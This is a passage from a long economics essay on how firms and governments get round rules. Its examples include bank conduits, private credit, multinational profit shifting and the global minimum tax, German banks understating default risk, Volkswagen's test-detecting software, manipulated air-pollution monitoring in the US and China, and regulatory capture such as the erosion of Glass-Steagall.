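| Required capital after the loss | 3 left | 5 short | 4.2 short |

The loss is the same in every column. With $8 million of capital, a bank could hold $100 million of loans on its books or, under the 2004 rule, guarantee $1 billion of loans held in conduits.

American banks also faced a second test, which compared capital with total assets and ignored risk weights. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts in similar vehicles, the body that sets American accounting standards moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets, where they would have counted in the second test. The new standard exempted a conduit if someone else had agreed to bear its expected loss, which is the average loss that past defaults would predict. For highly rated assets, that loss was tiny.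 Banks sold outsiders notes that covered it, worth about 0.1 per cent of the assets by one estimate. If $100 million of loans lost $5 million, the noteholders would lose about $100,000 and the bank the other $4.9 million. Citigroup restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

Acharya and colleagues have good evidence that the capital rules were the motive. The market for asset-backed commercial paper stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and picked up again in late 2004, after regulators had confirmed the lower capital charge. It grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Large banks with less equity relative to their assets had more paper under liquidity guarantees but no more under credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection without saving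 the bank any capital. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the books, sponsored no conduits.

Conduit profits support the same conclusion. Two banks that reported their income from conduits earned about 0.1 per cent a year on the amount committed. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the capital for the same assets on the books would have cost about 0.4 per cent a year. On $100 million, a bank gained $100,000 a year with the lower capital charge and would have lost $300,000 under the full charge. These are rough figures, but if they are anywhere near right, few conduits would have been worth running under the Spanish rule.

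On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors stopped renewing conduit paper. The amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December. Nobody who held paper under a liquidity or credit guarantee lost money, and only 2.5 per cent of all conduit paper defaulted by the end of 2008. If the assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, most of it at commercial banks, and outside investors lost about $2 billion to $5 billion. The true loss rate isn't public, so these totals could be well off. The split between banks and investors depends much less on that rate, because the split follows from who got repaid.

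Regulators ended the special treatment in January 2010. A final rule from the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, and three other agencies removed the exclusion that had kept these conduits out of risk-weighted assets. The rule let banks phase in the effect over four quarters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule for Regulatory Capital Standards* (2010). By then the run on conduits had already ended much of this activity.

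### Lending by funds instead of banks

Regulators raised capital requirements after the crisis, and lending to companies then grew quickly outside banks. Much of it is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies, often medium-sized ones owned by private equity firms. The private credit market had reached $1.7 trillion in 2023. This looks like the conduit case again, with a tighter rule and a related industry that the rule doesn't cover.

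The research is divided. *Private Credit Markets* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one study that attributes two-thirds of non-bank lending to regulatory constraints on banks. It also cites *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024, revised February 2026), which casts doubt on a simple arbitrage explanation. That paper examined business development companies, a type of private credit fund that has to publish its loans and debts. If funds had taken over this lending to escape capital requirements, they should hold less capital than banks. The median fund had capital worth 36 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, far more than banks. After Chernenko and colleagues applied the Federal Reserve's severe recession test, the funds' capital ratio averaged 30.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for banks in the 2024 tests.

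Capital rules still affect who lends to whom. In working out how much capital it needs, a bank has to count the whole of a direct loan to a medium-sized company, but it can count only 20 per cent of a loan to a fund made through a vehicle with enough collateral. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, $100 lent directly ties up $8 of capital, while $100 lent to the fund's vehicle ties up $1.60. The direct loan earns about $6.50 above the benchmark interest rate, or 81 cents per dollar of capital. The loan to the vehicle earns about $2.65 above the benchmark, or $1.66 per dollar of capital, which is about twice as much. These figures are before the bank's costs and loan losses, which are also lower on the loan to the fund.

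So banks have a reason to lend to the funds and let the funds lend to the companies. Lord King, a former governor of the Bank of England, similarly told a UK Parliament committee that risk weights create incentives to lend through one kind of institution rather than another. But the funds' investors take the first loss, whereas investors in conduits lost almost nothing. A bank typically lends a fund about $65 against $100 of good loans, so the fund's investors bear the first $35 of losses. The economic substance has therefore changed, in the sense used earlier, and calling this regulatory arbitrage stretches the term.

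Regulation may have pushed lending out of banks in other ways. Chernenko and colleagues think that bank supervision makes risky loans more expensive to manage, and that official guidance on loans to indebted companies may have discouraged banks from making some of them. Funds also have a tax advantage. Doerr (2026), in *Financing the digital economy*, gives a cause that has little to do with rules. Private credit helped to finance digital businesses, such as software companies that may have plenty of income but no factory to pledge, by lending against their cash flows and intangible assets.

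Regulators may have wanted some of the shift. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that British banks before 2008 had held assets "not consistent with the purpose of banking", and that the banks' share of company lending fell while they were rebuilding their capital. City AM's *Andrew Bailey* reports that the current governor of the Bank of England wants lighter rules for private credit than for banks, because banks' debts are the money people spend and so a bank collapse does more harm. A loan that moves to a well-capitalised fund is a success for a rule meant to keep risky loans away from people's deposits, but it escapes a rule meant to limit risky lending in the whole economy. Capital rules have had both aims at different times, so it is hard to judge whether the shift counts as getting round them.

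It would become easier if the risk turned out to be returning to banks. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports the Boston Fed's finding that bank lending to private credit has grown over the past decade, in a market that is hard for outsiders to see into. The $35 cushion is large, but it is reliable only if the fund values its loans accurately. American regulators have meanwhile begun to ease some of the pressure. *Private Credit Sector Could Benefit From New Bank Capital Rules* (PYMNTS), citing a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, says they are drafting capital rules to encourage banks to lend more themselves.

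### Shifting profits to low-tax countries

Company tax applies to profit made in a country, and a multinational group has considerable control over where it makes its profit. Its subsidiaries sell goods, services and rights to one another, and the prices they charge, called transfer prices, affect how much profit each one reports. Most countries require subsidiaries to charge the price that unrelated firms would have agreed. This rule works for crude oil, which has a market price, but it is harder to apply to a patent, because unrelated firms don't sell identical patents that could be used for comparison.

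Suppose a drug company sells a medicine for $100 in a country that taxes profit at 25 per cent. Making and selling it costs $40, so the profit is $60 and the tax is $15. The company then moves the patent to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 per cent tax, and pays that subsidiary a royalty of $50 per sale. It reports a profit of $10 at home and pays $2.50 in tax. The subsidiary reports a profit of $50 and also pays $2.50. The total tax has fallen from $15 to $5, though the laboratory, the factory and the patients have not moved. If the home tax authority challenges the royalty and gets it cut to $30, the total tax rises to $9, but the company still saves $6.

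In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, published in 2023, the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens by comparing foreign-owned firms there with local ones. Suppose foreign-owned firms in a haven pay $10 billion in wages and report $50 billion in profit, while local firms earn 50 cents of profit per dollar of wages. The method counts $5 billion as normal profit and the other $45 billion as shifted. In Ireland, foreign-owned firms reported around $8 of profit per dollar of wages. The economists concluded that multinationals worldwide shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries in 2015, or more than $600 billion.

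Wier and Zucman then estimated the shifted share from 1975 to 2019. It rises from almost nothing in the mid-1970s to 37 per cent in 2019, when the amount was close to $1 trillion. They put the lost revenue at about 10 per cent of the company tax that governments collected. If these estimates are right, they are the clearest evidence of erosion in any of these cases.

Other economists dispute how much profit is shifted. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argued that widely used American statistics count some profit twice when one foreign subsidiary owns another, and that correcting this removes most of the US tax loss in some earlier estimates. Zucman and his co-authors say that their own measure leaves such income out. Another objection is that foreign-owned firms in Ireland may be more profitable than Irish ones because they have better products, yet the method counts all of the difference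 as shifting. Estimates based on individual firms' accounts also tend to be smaller. In a widely cited review, the typical response was about 0.8 per cent more reported profit for each percentage point cut from the tax rate. Zucman and his co-authors reply that the databases behind such studies often lack the accounts of the haven subsidiaries where the profit is booked.

The upward trend is somewhat more reliable than the estimated level. If double counting inflated every year's figure by the same proportion, correcting for it would still leave a rise since 1975, but if groups have built longer chains of subsidiaries over that time, part of the rise could come from the counting. The data for the early years are also thinner. Even so, an increase from almost nothing to more than a third is hard to attribute entirely to these problems, and tax authorities' disputes with companies show that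 the practice is common.

### The minimum tax

Governments made their first large joint attempt to fix the rules in October 2015, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, published a package of 15 measures. The package tightened the rules on transfer prices to assign profit to the places where people do the work and control the risk. It also required groups with revenue of at least €750 million to report their profit, tax and staff for each country.

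The shifted share stayed roughly flat. Wier and Zucman estimate it at 36 per cent in 2015 and 37 per cent in 2019, and a later estimate from the EU Tax Observatory, a research group that Zucman directs, is 35 per cent in 2022. The measures may still have helped, since the share had been rising for forty years and might have kept rising without them. Some also took effect slowly. Ireland closed the well-known "double Irish" scheme to newcomers in 2015 but let existing users keep it until the end of 2020. Still, seven years with little change is a disappointing result for such a large effort.

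The 2015 measures did not change the reason groups shift profits, which is that tax rates differ between countries. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to reduce that difference with a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large groups in every country where they operate. If a group pays less than that in one country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't, others where the group operates can. A haven that refuses to tax therefore leaves the money for another government to collect. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began to apply the tax in 2024, and several low-tax countries, including Ireland and Switzerland, introduced their own top-up taxes.

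In the drug company's case, the $50 of profit in the low-tax subsidiary is now taxed another 10 per cent, or $5. The total tax rises from $5 to $10, against $15 with no shifting. Shifting a dollar still saves the company 10 cents, down from 20. The rules also exempt some profit in proportion to a subsidiary's payroll and physical assets, so a group can lower the top-up tax by moving real jobs and factories there. OECD economists estimated in January 2024 that the tax would cut profit shifting by about half. The EU Tax Observatory thought that exemptions had roughly halved the revenue promised by the 2021 agreement.

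Those estimates came before the United States withdrew its support. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the country, and Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the new rules to American companies. Congress dropped the draft after the other G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exempt American companies from the main parts of the system. In January 2026 the wider group of about 147 countries and territories adopted the exemption, with a review due by 2029.

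For financial years from 2026, other countries can't charge a group with an American parent for its low-taxed profits elsewhere. The country where the profit sits can still collect a top-up tax on it. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at roughly 13 to 14 per cent, but it applies to a group's average tax rate across countries. Suppose an American group earns $50 in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent and $50 in one that taxes it at 25 per cent. Its average rate is 15 per cent, so it owes the United States nothing more. A French group with the same profits would owe a $5 top-up on the first $50. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman found that American multinationals, the groups now exempt, shift about twice as much profit, relative to their foreign earnings, as others do.

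At the end of 2026, the 15 per cent minimum tax therefore applies to most large groups whose parent company is in a country that adopted it. It applies to American groups mainly in host countries that have their own top-up tax. Companies had until mid-2026 to file their first returns under the new system, so most figures for its effect on profit shifting are still projections.

### How long the gaps stayed open

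The three cases differ greatly in closing time, and in whether anyone closed the gap at all.

| Way round | In use from | What ended or narrowed it | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodollar deposits, for large depositors | About 1960 | Ceilings on large deposits at home lifted, 1970 and 1973 | 10 to 13 years |
| Money market funds, for small savers | Early 1970s | Banks allowed to pay market rates, 1982 | About 10 years |
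| Conduits with liquidity guarantees | Basel I taking full effect, end of 1992 | Capital rule of January 2010 | About 17 years |
| Profit shifting | 1970s at the latest | Minimum tax from 2024, with the American exemption from 2026 | About 50 years, still partly open |

In the first two rows, the Federal Reserve and Congress removed the limits and left the ways round them in place, so the times aren't really closing times. The time in the third row depends on the starting date. Conduits are older than Basel I, but the American rule that made their special treatment permanent dates only from July 2004. Counting from that rule would give five and a half years.

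These figures fit Kane's view that regulators respond too slowly, but little of the delay came from failing to notice. The Federal Reserve was dealing with Eurodollar deposits by 1969. American accountants tried to bring conduits onto the books in 2003, and a year later the bank regulators, who knew the facts, decided to require only a tenth of the normal capital. Spain and Portugal had the same information and required the full amount. Tax officials had known about transfer prices for decades before 2015, but no single country could do much about another country's tax rate.

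Kane's 2013 paper explains part of this better. He argues that authorities hesitate to undo an innovation once it is widely used, and that its users acquire something like a squatter's right. By 1981, a great many ordinary savers used money market funds. If officials leave a gap open for its first few years, it may be much harder to close later, even if they understand it well by then.

Delays this long matter even if agents seldom find new ways round a rule. If they find one every twenty years, the model of open gaps implies that the rule has a gap open 10 per cent of the time when each repair takes two years, and 57 per cent of the time when each takes 17 years, as with conduits.

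## Distorting the measurements a rule depends on

Regulators rarely see the conduct they care about, so they base penalties on measurements of it, such as a bank's estimate of how risky its loans are or a car's exhaust emissions during a test. An agent that stays within a rule's scope can therefore satisfy the rule by changing either its conduct or the measurement.

Suppose a factory's emissions measure 120 units and the limit is 100. Cutting emissions costs $10 a unit, so complying would cost $200. If falsifying the reading costs $3 a unit, including the effort and the expected penalty, the factory can appear to comply for $60. If that cost stayed at $3, lowering the limit to 80 would lead the factory to falsify more without making the air any cleaner. But larger distortions are easier to detect, so each further unit costs more to hide, and once that cost passes $10 the factory will start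 to cut emissions. Rules like this should therefore produce a mixture of real and apparent compliance, with the most distortion where it saves the most money and is hardest to detect.

Agents can distort a reading if they produce it themselves or know when someone else will take it, and Goodhart's law applies in both cases. German banks and Chinese cities distorted readings they produced themselves, while Volkswagen and American counties distorted readings whose timing they knew.

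### German banks' estimates of their own risk

Under Basel I, almost every company loan required the same capital, so banks had a reason to pick the riskier ones, which paid more interest. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to tie capital to risk. A bank could keep fixed capital charges (the standard approach) or use its own statistical models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. A formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement, so a bank that reported a lower probability needed less capital.

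In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) checked these estimates against the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012. Because the systems were expensive, only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample applied to use models, but those 45 made about half of the loans.

Germany introduced the models in stages, which made a clean comparison possible. A bank moved its loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, after the supervisor approved the model for that portfolio. The process could take five years, because the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and supervisors couldn't examine hundreds of models at once. Every loan in a portfolio moved together and for good, so the bank couldn't hold back the unfavourable ones. Meanwhile, the bank reported default probabilities for loans under both systems,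 but the estimates affected its capital only in the portfolios that had moved.

Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of the 45 banks. One loan is in a portfolio where the bank's own estimate of default risk already sets the required capital, and the other is in a portfolio still waiting for approval to move to that system. Both banks estimate the chance that the same firm will default in the same year, so their estimates should be about equal. Behn and colleagues found that the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower where it set capital. For the median loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the required capital from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09 per €100 of unsecured lending.

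They also compared the estimates with actual default rates. In the model-based portfolios, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8 per cent, but 2.6 per cent of the loans defaulted. In the same banks' other portfolios, the average estimate was 2.6 per cent and the default rate was 2.2 per cent. The recession of 2008 and 2009 can't explain the difference, because it affected both kinds of portfolio and the model-based estimates remained too low through the recovery.

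The table divides the model-based loans into four groups of equal number, from the safest to the riskiest according to the banks' own reports.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 unsecured, from reported probabilities | Capital per €100 unsecured, from actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
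| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The distortion was largest for the safest borrowers, where it saved the most capital. The formula is steepest for them, so slightly lowering an already low default probability frees a lot of capital. If actual default rates had set the requirement, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent more, including €24.4 billion for the safest group. The €34.7 billion is a rough estimate of the missing capital and includes any honest forecasting errors, so the comparison of loans to the same firm is better evidence of how the rule affected the banks' estimates.

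The banks seem to have known that their risk estimates were too low, because they charged more interest on the model-based loans. The average rate was 8.8 per cent on those loans and 7.9 per cent on the others, and the gap held even for loans to the same firm in the same year. A bank that believed its own low estimate would have had no reason to charge more. Supervisors couldn't run this check, because banks didn't report interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to work the rates out from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only a small share of the loans. The higher rates might also reflect a tendency of some loans to default together, which makes a portfolio riskier than its average loan. Behn and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the model-based loans defaulted more often in good years as well as bad ones.

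Banks with more discretion seem to have used it to lower their capital requirements. In the simpler version of the system, a bank estimated only the probability of default. In the advanced version, it also estimated how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose. Loans under the advanced version had lower capital requirements and higher actual losses. In the last three years, though, estimates of default probability were less accurate under the simpler version, perhaps because banks using the advanced one could reduce their required capital through the two additional estimates, which were harder to check. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it relies on averages, and the differences were mostly not statistically significant once Behn and colleagues controlled for firms and banks.

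The shortfall came mainly from new lending, rather than from bank staff marking down existing estimates as soon as they counted. When an existing borrower's loans moved to the new system, the reported probability of default did not change significantly. A sudden drop would have caught the supervisor's eye. For loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it, and 2010 defaults by about 1 point more. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference.

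One way this could happen is through the judgements that go into a model, such as how well a firm is managed. A loan officer who hears something worrying about a new customer has less reason to record it if doing so means the bank must hold more capital. The model's predictions then get worse even though its formula stays the same. Behn and colleagues say they are not suggesting outright fraud, and Goodhart's law can apply without it.

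The results have other possible explanations. A firm may borrow from whichever bank's model rates it most generously, so that each bank wins the customers whose risk it has underestimated. Banks may have submitted their most optimistic models for approval first, although that fits poorly with a shortfall that came from new loans. Approved models may have been too rigid, so that banks had to keep using them even when they had better information, but in that case more discretion should have helped. Supervisors may have tolerated the low figures to encourage lending, although their later speeches suggest they were surprised.

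Banks deliberately saving capital explains more of the pattern than any of these. Banks that had little capital, or that relied more on lending for income, reported lower probabilities of default for the same firm than other banks did. Which explanation is right matters less for the safety of the banking system, since banks end up with too little capital in every case.

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the accords, agreed on a higher minimum for reported default probabilities and a limit on how far models can reduce a bank's total capital requirement. The European Union began to phase in that limit in 2025, 18 years after the models were introduced. The limit restricts how much a bank can gain from inaccurate estimates, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

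### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

A laboratory emissions test runs a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds so that results are comparable between cars. The fixed pattern also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software in certain diesel cars that detected a test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

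The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports from the Justice Department's case that engineers began designing the software to meet American standards due in 2007. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) describes a 2014 update by Volkswagen that helped the software identify tests more accurately by reading the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car during a test on rollers. One stated purpose of the update was to put less stress on the emissions controls, probably by running them less often.

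In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, exposed the gap by measuring emissions on the road. They didn't have to understand the software or know that it existed. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015. Affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, so the gap took about seven years to close. In 2017 the Justice Department announced that Volkswagen would plead guilty to conspiracy, to obstruction of justice for destroying documents and to importing cars using false statements, and would pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

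### The gap between laboratory and road

European carmakers prepared their test cars within the rules of the old laboratory test, for instance by choosing tyres that rolled easily and charging the battery beforehand. Most of the distortion in car testing needed no secret software. The International Council on Clean Transportation compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies, and found that real emissions were about 8 per cent above the official figure for cars new in 2001 and about 39 per cent above for cars new in 2017.

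The average official emissions figure for new cars in the EU fell by about 30 per cent over those years. If real emissions went from 1.08 to 1.39 times the official figure, they fell by only about 10 per cent, so two-thirds of the apparent reduction did not happen on the road. The rule became less effective over more than a decade, although cars did get somewhat cleaner.

The EU replaced the test between 2017 and 2018 with a longer, faster one that left less room for preparation. It also added road tests that measure nitrogen oxides with portable equipment. Carmakers at first had a reason to inflate their carbon dioxide results, because the EU planned to set later targets relative to results on the new test. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that they were declaring higher figures than they had measured, and the EU changed the rule to use the measured figures. The new test removed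 most of the old gap, but the gap then began to grow again. The ICCT's figures for Germany put it at about 8 per cent for cars new in 2018 and 14 per cent for those new in 2022.

Since 2021 new cars in the EU have also had to record how much fuel they use. The Commission's first results, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars from 2021 emitted about 20 per cent more than their official figures. This figure isn't directly comparable with the German series, which relies on drivers who choose to log their fuel.

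Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on petrol, emitted about 3.5 times their official figure. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, used later official data to calculate a ratio of almost five for hybrids registered in 2023. The official formula assumed that drivers run on electricity far more often than they do. Carmakers could therefore lower their official average by selling more hybrids, without falsifying anything. In 2025 the EU began to phase in a more realistic assumption.

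### American air on unmonitored days

The EPA sets limits on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air, and penalises counties whose monitors show too much of it. Factories in those counties face stricter permits, and the local government can lose federal money for roads. Many monitors sample only one day in six. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. It publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

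*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare pollution on the one day in six when ground monitors ran with pollution on the other five. The satellite estimates how much sunlight the particles in the air block, whether or not a monitor is running. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, pollution between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. It was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

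Several checks link the dip to the rule. It didn't appear around sites that sampled every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit. After the EPA retired a monitor, pollution on the days it would have sampled rose to roughly the level of other days, even though the calendar still showed which days those were. So places had been cutting pollution for a day at a time, and there was little sign that they polluted more later in the week to compensate.

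The difference averaged only 1.6 per cent, but it was much larger when a county risked breaking the limit. It was over 7 per cent after a month in which fine particles had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no difference when pollution had been far below the limit. If a county's monitors recorded 14.6 micrograms on sampling days and pollution was 7 per cent higher on the rest, the true average would be about 15.4, and the county would break the limit while appearing to comply. Few counties could have escaped a penalty this way, because the limit applies to a three-year average and the large differences appeared only after months of high pollution.

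Individual factories are unlikely to have coordinated this on their own, since they don't usually see last month's readings. Local governments do, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that these warnings were about 10 per cent more likely to begin on a sampling day, which is evidence that officials responded to the calendar. But the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data, so it can't explain the whole dip.

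Sampling every third day cut the average difference to less than 0.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. A random schedule would also make sampling days harder to predict, but the EPA avoided one because of the administrative cost. More frequent sampling helps less if the local government can switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

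### Chinese cities before and after automation

China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality, and for years it relied on readings that the cities' own environmental bureaus collected and reported. Nobody checked the readings, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. From 2012 the government connected the monitors to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time and raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations didn't match. The equipment that measured PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide) stayed the same, so any sudden change in the readings had to come from the air itself or from how people had handled the readings.

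Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after 654 stations in 123 cities switched to automated monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average reading after automation. The old readings had therefore left out roughly a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements showed no jump, and the higher readings lasted. Cities that automated early might have picked a convenient season, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that waited for their deadline. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held with different weather data and statistical controls.

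The cities mainly underreported PM10, which determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which seldom affected the index, rose by only 6 per cent after automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. The extent of underreporting varied widely between cities. Of the 74 with enough data for separate estimates, 33 showed a statistically significant jump in reported PM10 after automation, and in 12 the estimated jump was above 75 micrograms. Underreporting was more common in poorer and more polluted cities, but Greenstone and colleagues found no clear link with the share of officials convicted of corruption. This suggests that pressure to meet targets mattered more than unusually dishonest staff.

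### After measurement left the cities' hands

Automation stopped the cities from editing the numbers, but they still ran the stations. Some sprayed water near the sensors to bring the dust down. Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* reports that officials in Xi'an allegedly covered sensors with cotton, and that odd readings led the national overseer to suspect them. In 2016 the central government therefore handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself, and gave each one cities scattered over several provinces so that no firm would grow close to local officials.

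The cities could still offer those firms other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that after the handover, the chance that a city gave a contract to the firm monitoring it in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. Once a city had signed such a contract, reported pollution fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but satellite readings did not change significantly. Local regulators also penalised fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station.

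Cities weren't assigned these contracts at random, so something else could have changed when they signed. But reported pollution wasn't falling before they signed, as it might have been if a city was rewarding a firm that had already been lenient. The rise in contracts came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger and so could still hope for promotion, which suggests a motive.

Fisman and colleagues estimate that the contracts cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the improvement in actual air quality in the more polluted cities that signed them. This estimate is rough because its benchmark for the improvement comes from a study of the earlier real-time monitors, not of the handover to private firms. Their estimate that the readings were distorted by 3 to 5 per cent is firmer. That is about a tenth of the distortion Greenstone and colleagues found before automation, but it covers different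 years and only the cities that signed contracts, and it excludes any tampering without contracts.

Taking measurement away from the cities removed much of the distortion, but leaders still needed good figures. They shifted their efforts from the numbers to the sensors, and then to the firms that maintained the sensors. Each step was harder than the last and, as far as anyone can tell, gained them less. A government can go further by removing the monitor's incentive to please the people it monitors, as regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat tried to do with auditors, or by measuring continuously at the source, as the United States does at power plants.

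Researchers found all of these distortions with a second measurement that the agents had no reason to manipulate, such as satellite images, road tests, interest rates or actual defaults. Regulators could attach penalties to some of those measurements, but then agents would have a reason to manipulate them. The satellite that Zou used passes over at about 10:30 every morning, so if fines depended on its images, a factory could delay its emissions until the afternoon.

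## Getting the rule changed

An agent that moves its business or distorts a reading to avoid a rule has to keep doing so, and someone may stop it. If it gets the rule relaxed instead, the same conduct becomes legal. Counts of violations then become misleading. When a town raises a speed limit from 30 to 50, fewer drivers break it, even if they all drive faster.

Agents can ask a legislature to reword a rule, ask a regulator to interpret it more generously, or press for weaker enforcement. The last two need no legislative vote and attract less attention. Governments also seek changes on behalf of their firms, as the United States did when it won American companies an exemption from the main parts of the global minimum tax.

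### Why concentrated interests tend to win

The economist George Stigler set out the standard theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments can offer firms benefits such as subsidies and barriers to new competitors, and politicians want votes and money in return. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and to set lower limits where railways carried goods over distances short enough for trucks to compete.

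Suppose a rule change would transfer $1 billion from 100 million bank customers to ten banks. Each customer loses $10, which is less than the value of the time it would take to understand the proposal. Each bank gains $100 million and can afford a team of lawyers to argue for it. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that such large groups of customers rarely organise because each member would benefit from a campaign even if only the others paid for it.

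This advantage can grow over time. The public pays attention to banks after a crisis and then loses interest, while the banks keep lobbying. If an industry has a 5 per cent chance each year of getting a particular rule relaxed, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding within twenty years. The rule then stays relaxed until enough people care to tighten it again, which may take another crisis.

The main objection is that industries often lose. Between 1978 and 1980, Congress ended most of the controls that had protected American airlines and trucking companies from competition, although most of them opposed it. The gains went to millions of passengers and customers, who should have been the weaker side according to Stigler's theory. Sam Peltzman, who had developed the theory further, reviewed these reforms in 1989 and could explain only some of them, on the grounds that the controls had stopped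 bringing the industry much profit.

Capture is also easier to allege than to prove, since a good rule may suit the industry too. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended this and worked for it, so it isn't enough to show that a rule was loosened after the industry lobbied.

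### Glass-Steagall

The 1933 law that banned interest on demand deposits also separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell new shares and bonds. The separation is known as Glass-Steagall, after the law's sponsors, Senator Carter Glass and Representative Henry Steagall. Many in Congress believed that banks had sold their customers bad securities in the 1920s and put deposits at risk.

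The law barred a bank from affiliating with a firm "engaged principally" in securities business, but Congress didn't define "principally". In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that a bank's affiliate could deal in some securities that the bank itself could not, as long as they brought in no more than about 5 per cent of the affiliate's revenue. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, voted against. The investment banks' trade association sued and lost. In 1989 the Federal Reserve extended the permission to company bonds and shares and raised the limit to 10 per cent. It raised the limit again in December 1996, to 25 per cent.

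Banks could make more room under the limit by putting permitted business, such as trading government bonds, into the same affiliate. An affiliate with $1 billion of permitted revenue could earn this much from restricted securities:

| Decision | Limit as share of total revenue | Restricted revenue allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $53 million |
| 1989 | 10% | $111 million |
| 1996 | 25% | $333 million |

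The allowance grew more than sixfold in under ten years while the words of the statute stayed the same.

In *Derivatives and Deregulation* (2014), the sociologists Russell Funk and Daniel Hirschman argue that the interest rate swap, a new product, had meanwhile undermined the legal categories. In a swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither lends to the other. Suppose a company agrees to pay a bank 7 per cent a year on $100 million and to receive the market rate. If the market rate is 9 per cent, the bank pays the company the difference of $2 million. A swap resembled a loan, a security and a futures contract without clearly being any of them, so for years it escaped the rules for all three. Commercial and investment banks both sold swaps and became direct competitors.

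Glass-Steagall had lasted partly because investment banks defended it against commercial banks that wanted to enter their business. Once the two industries were competing anyway, investment banks had less to protect. Funk and Hirschman's account rests on a single history, and it can't show how much of the change came from swaps rather than from other pressures, such as large companies borrowing directly from investors instead of from banks.

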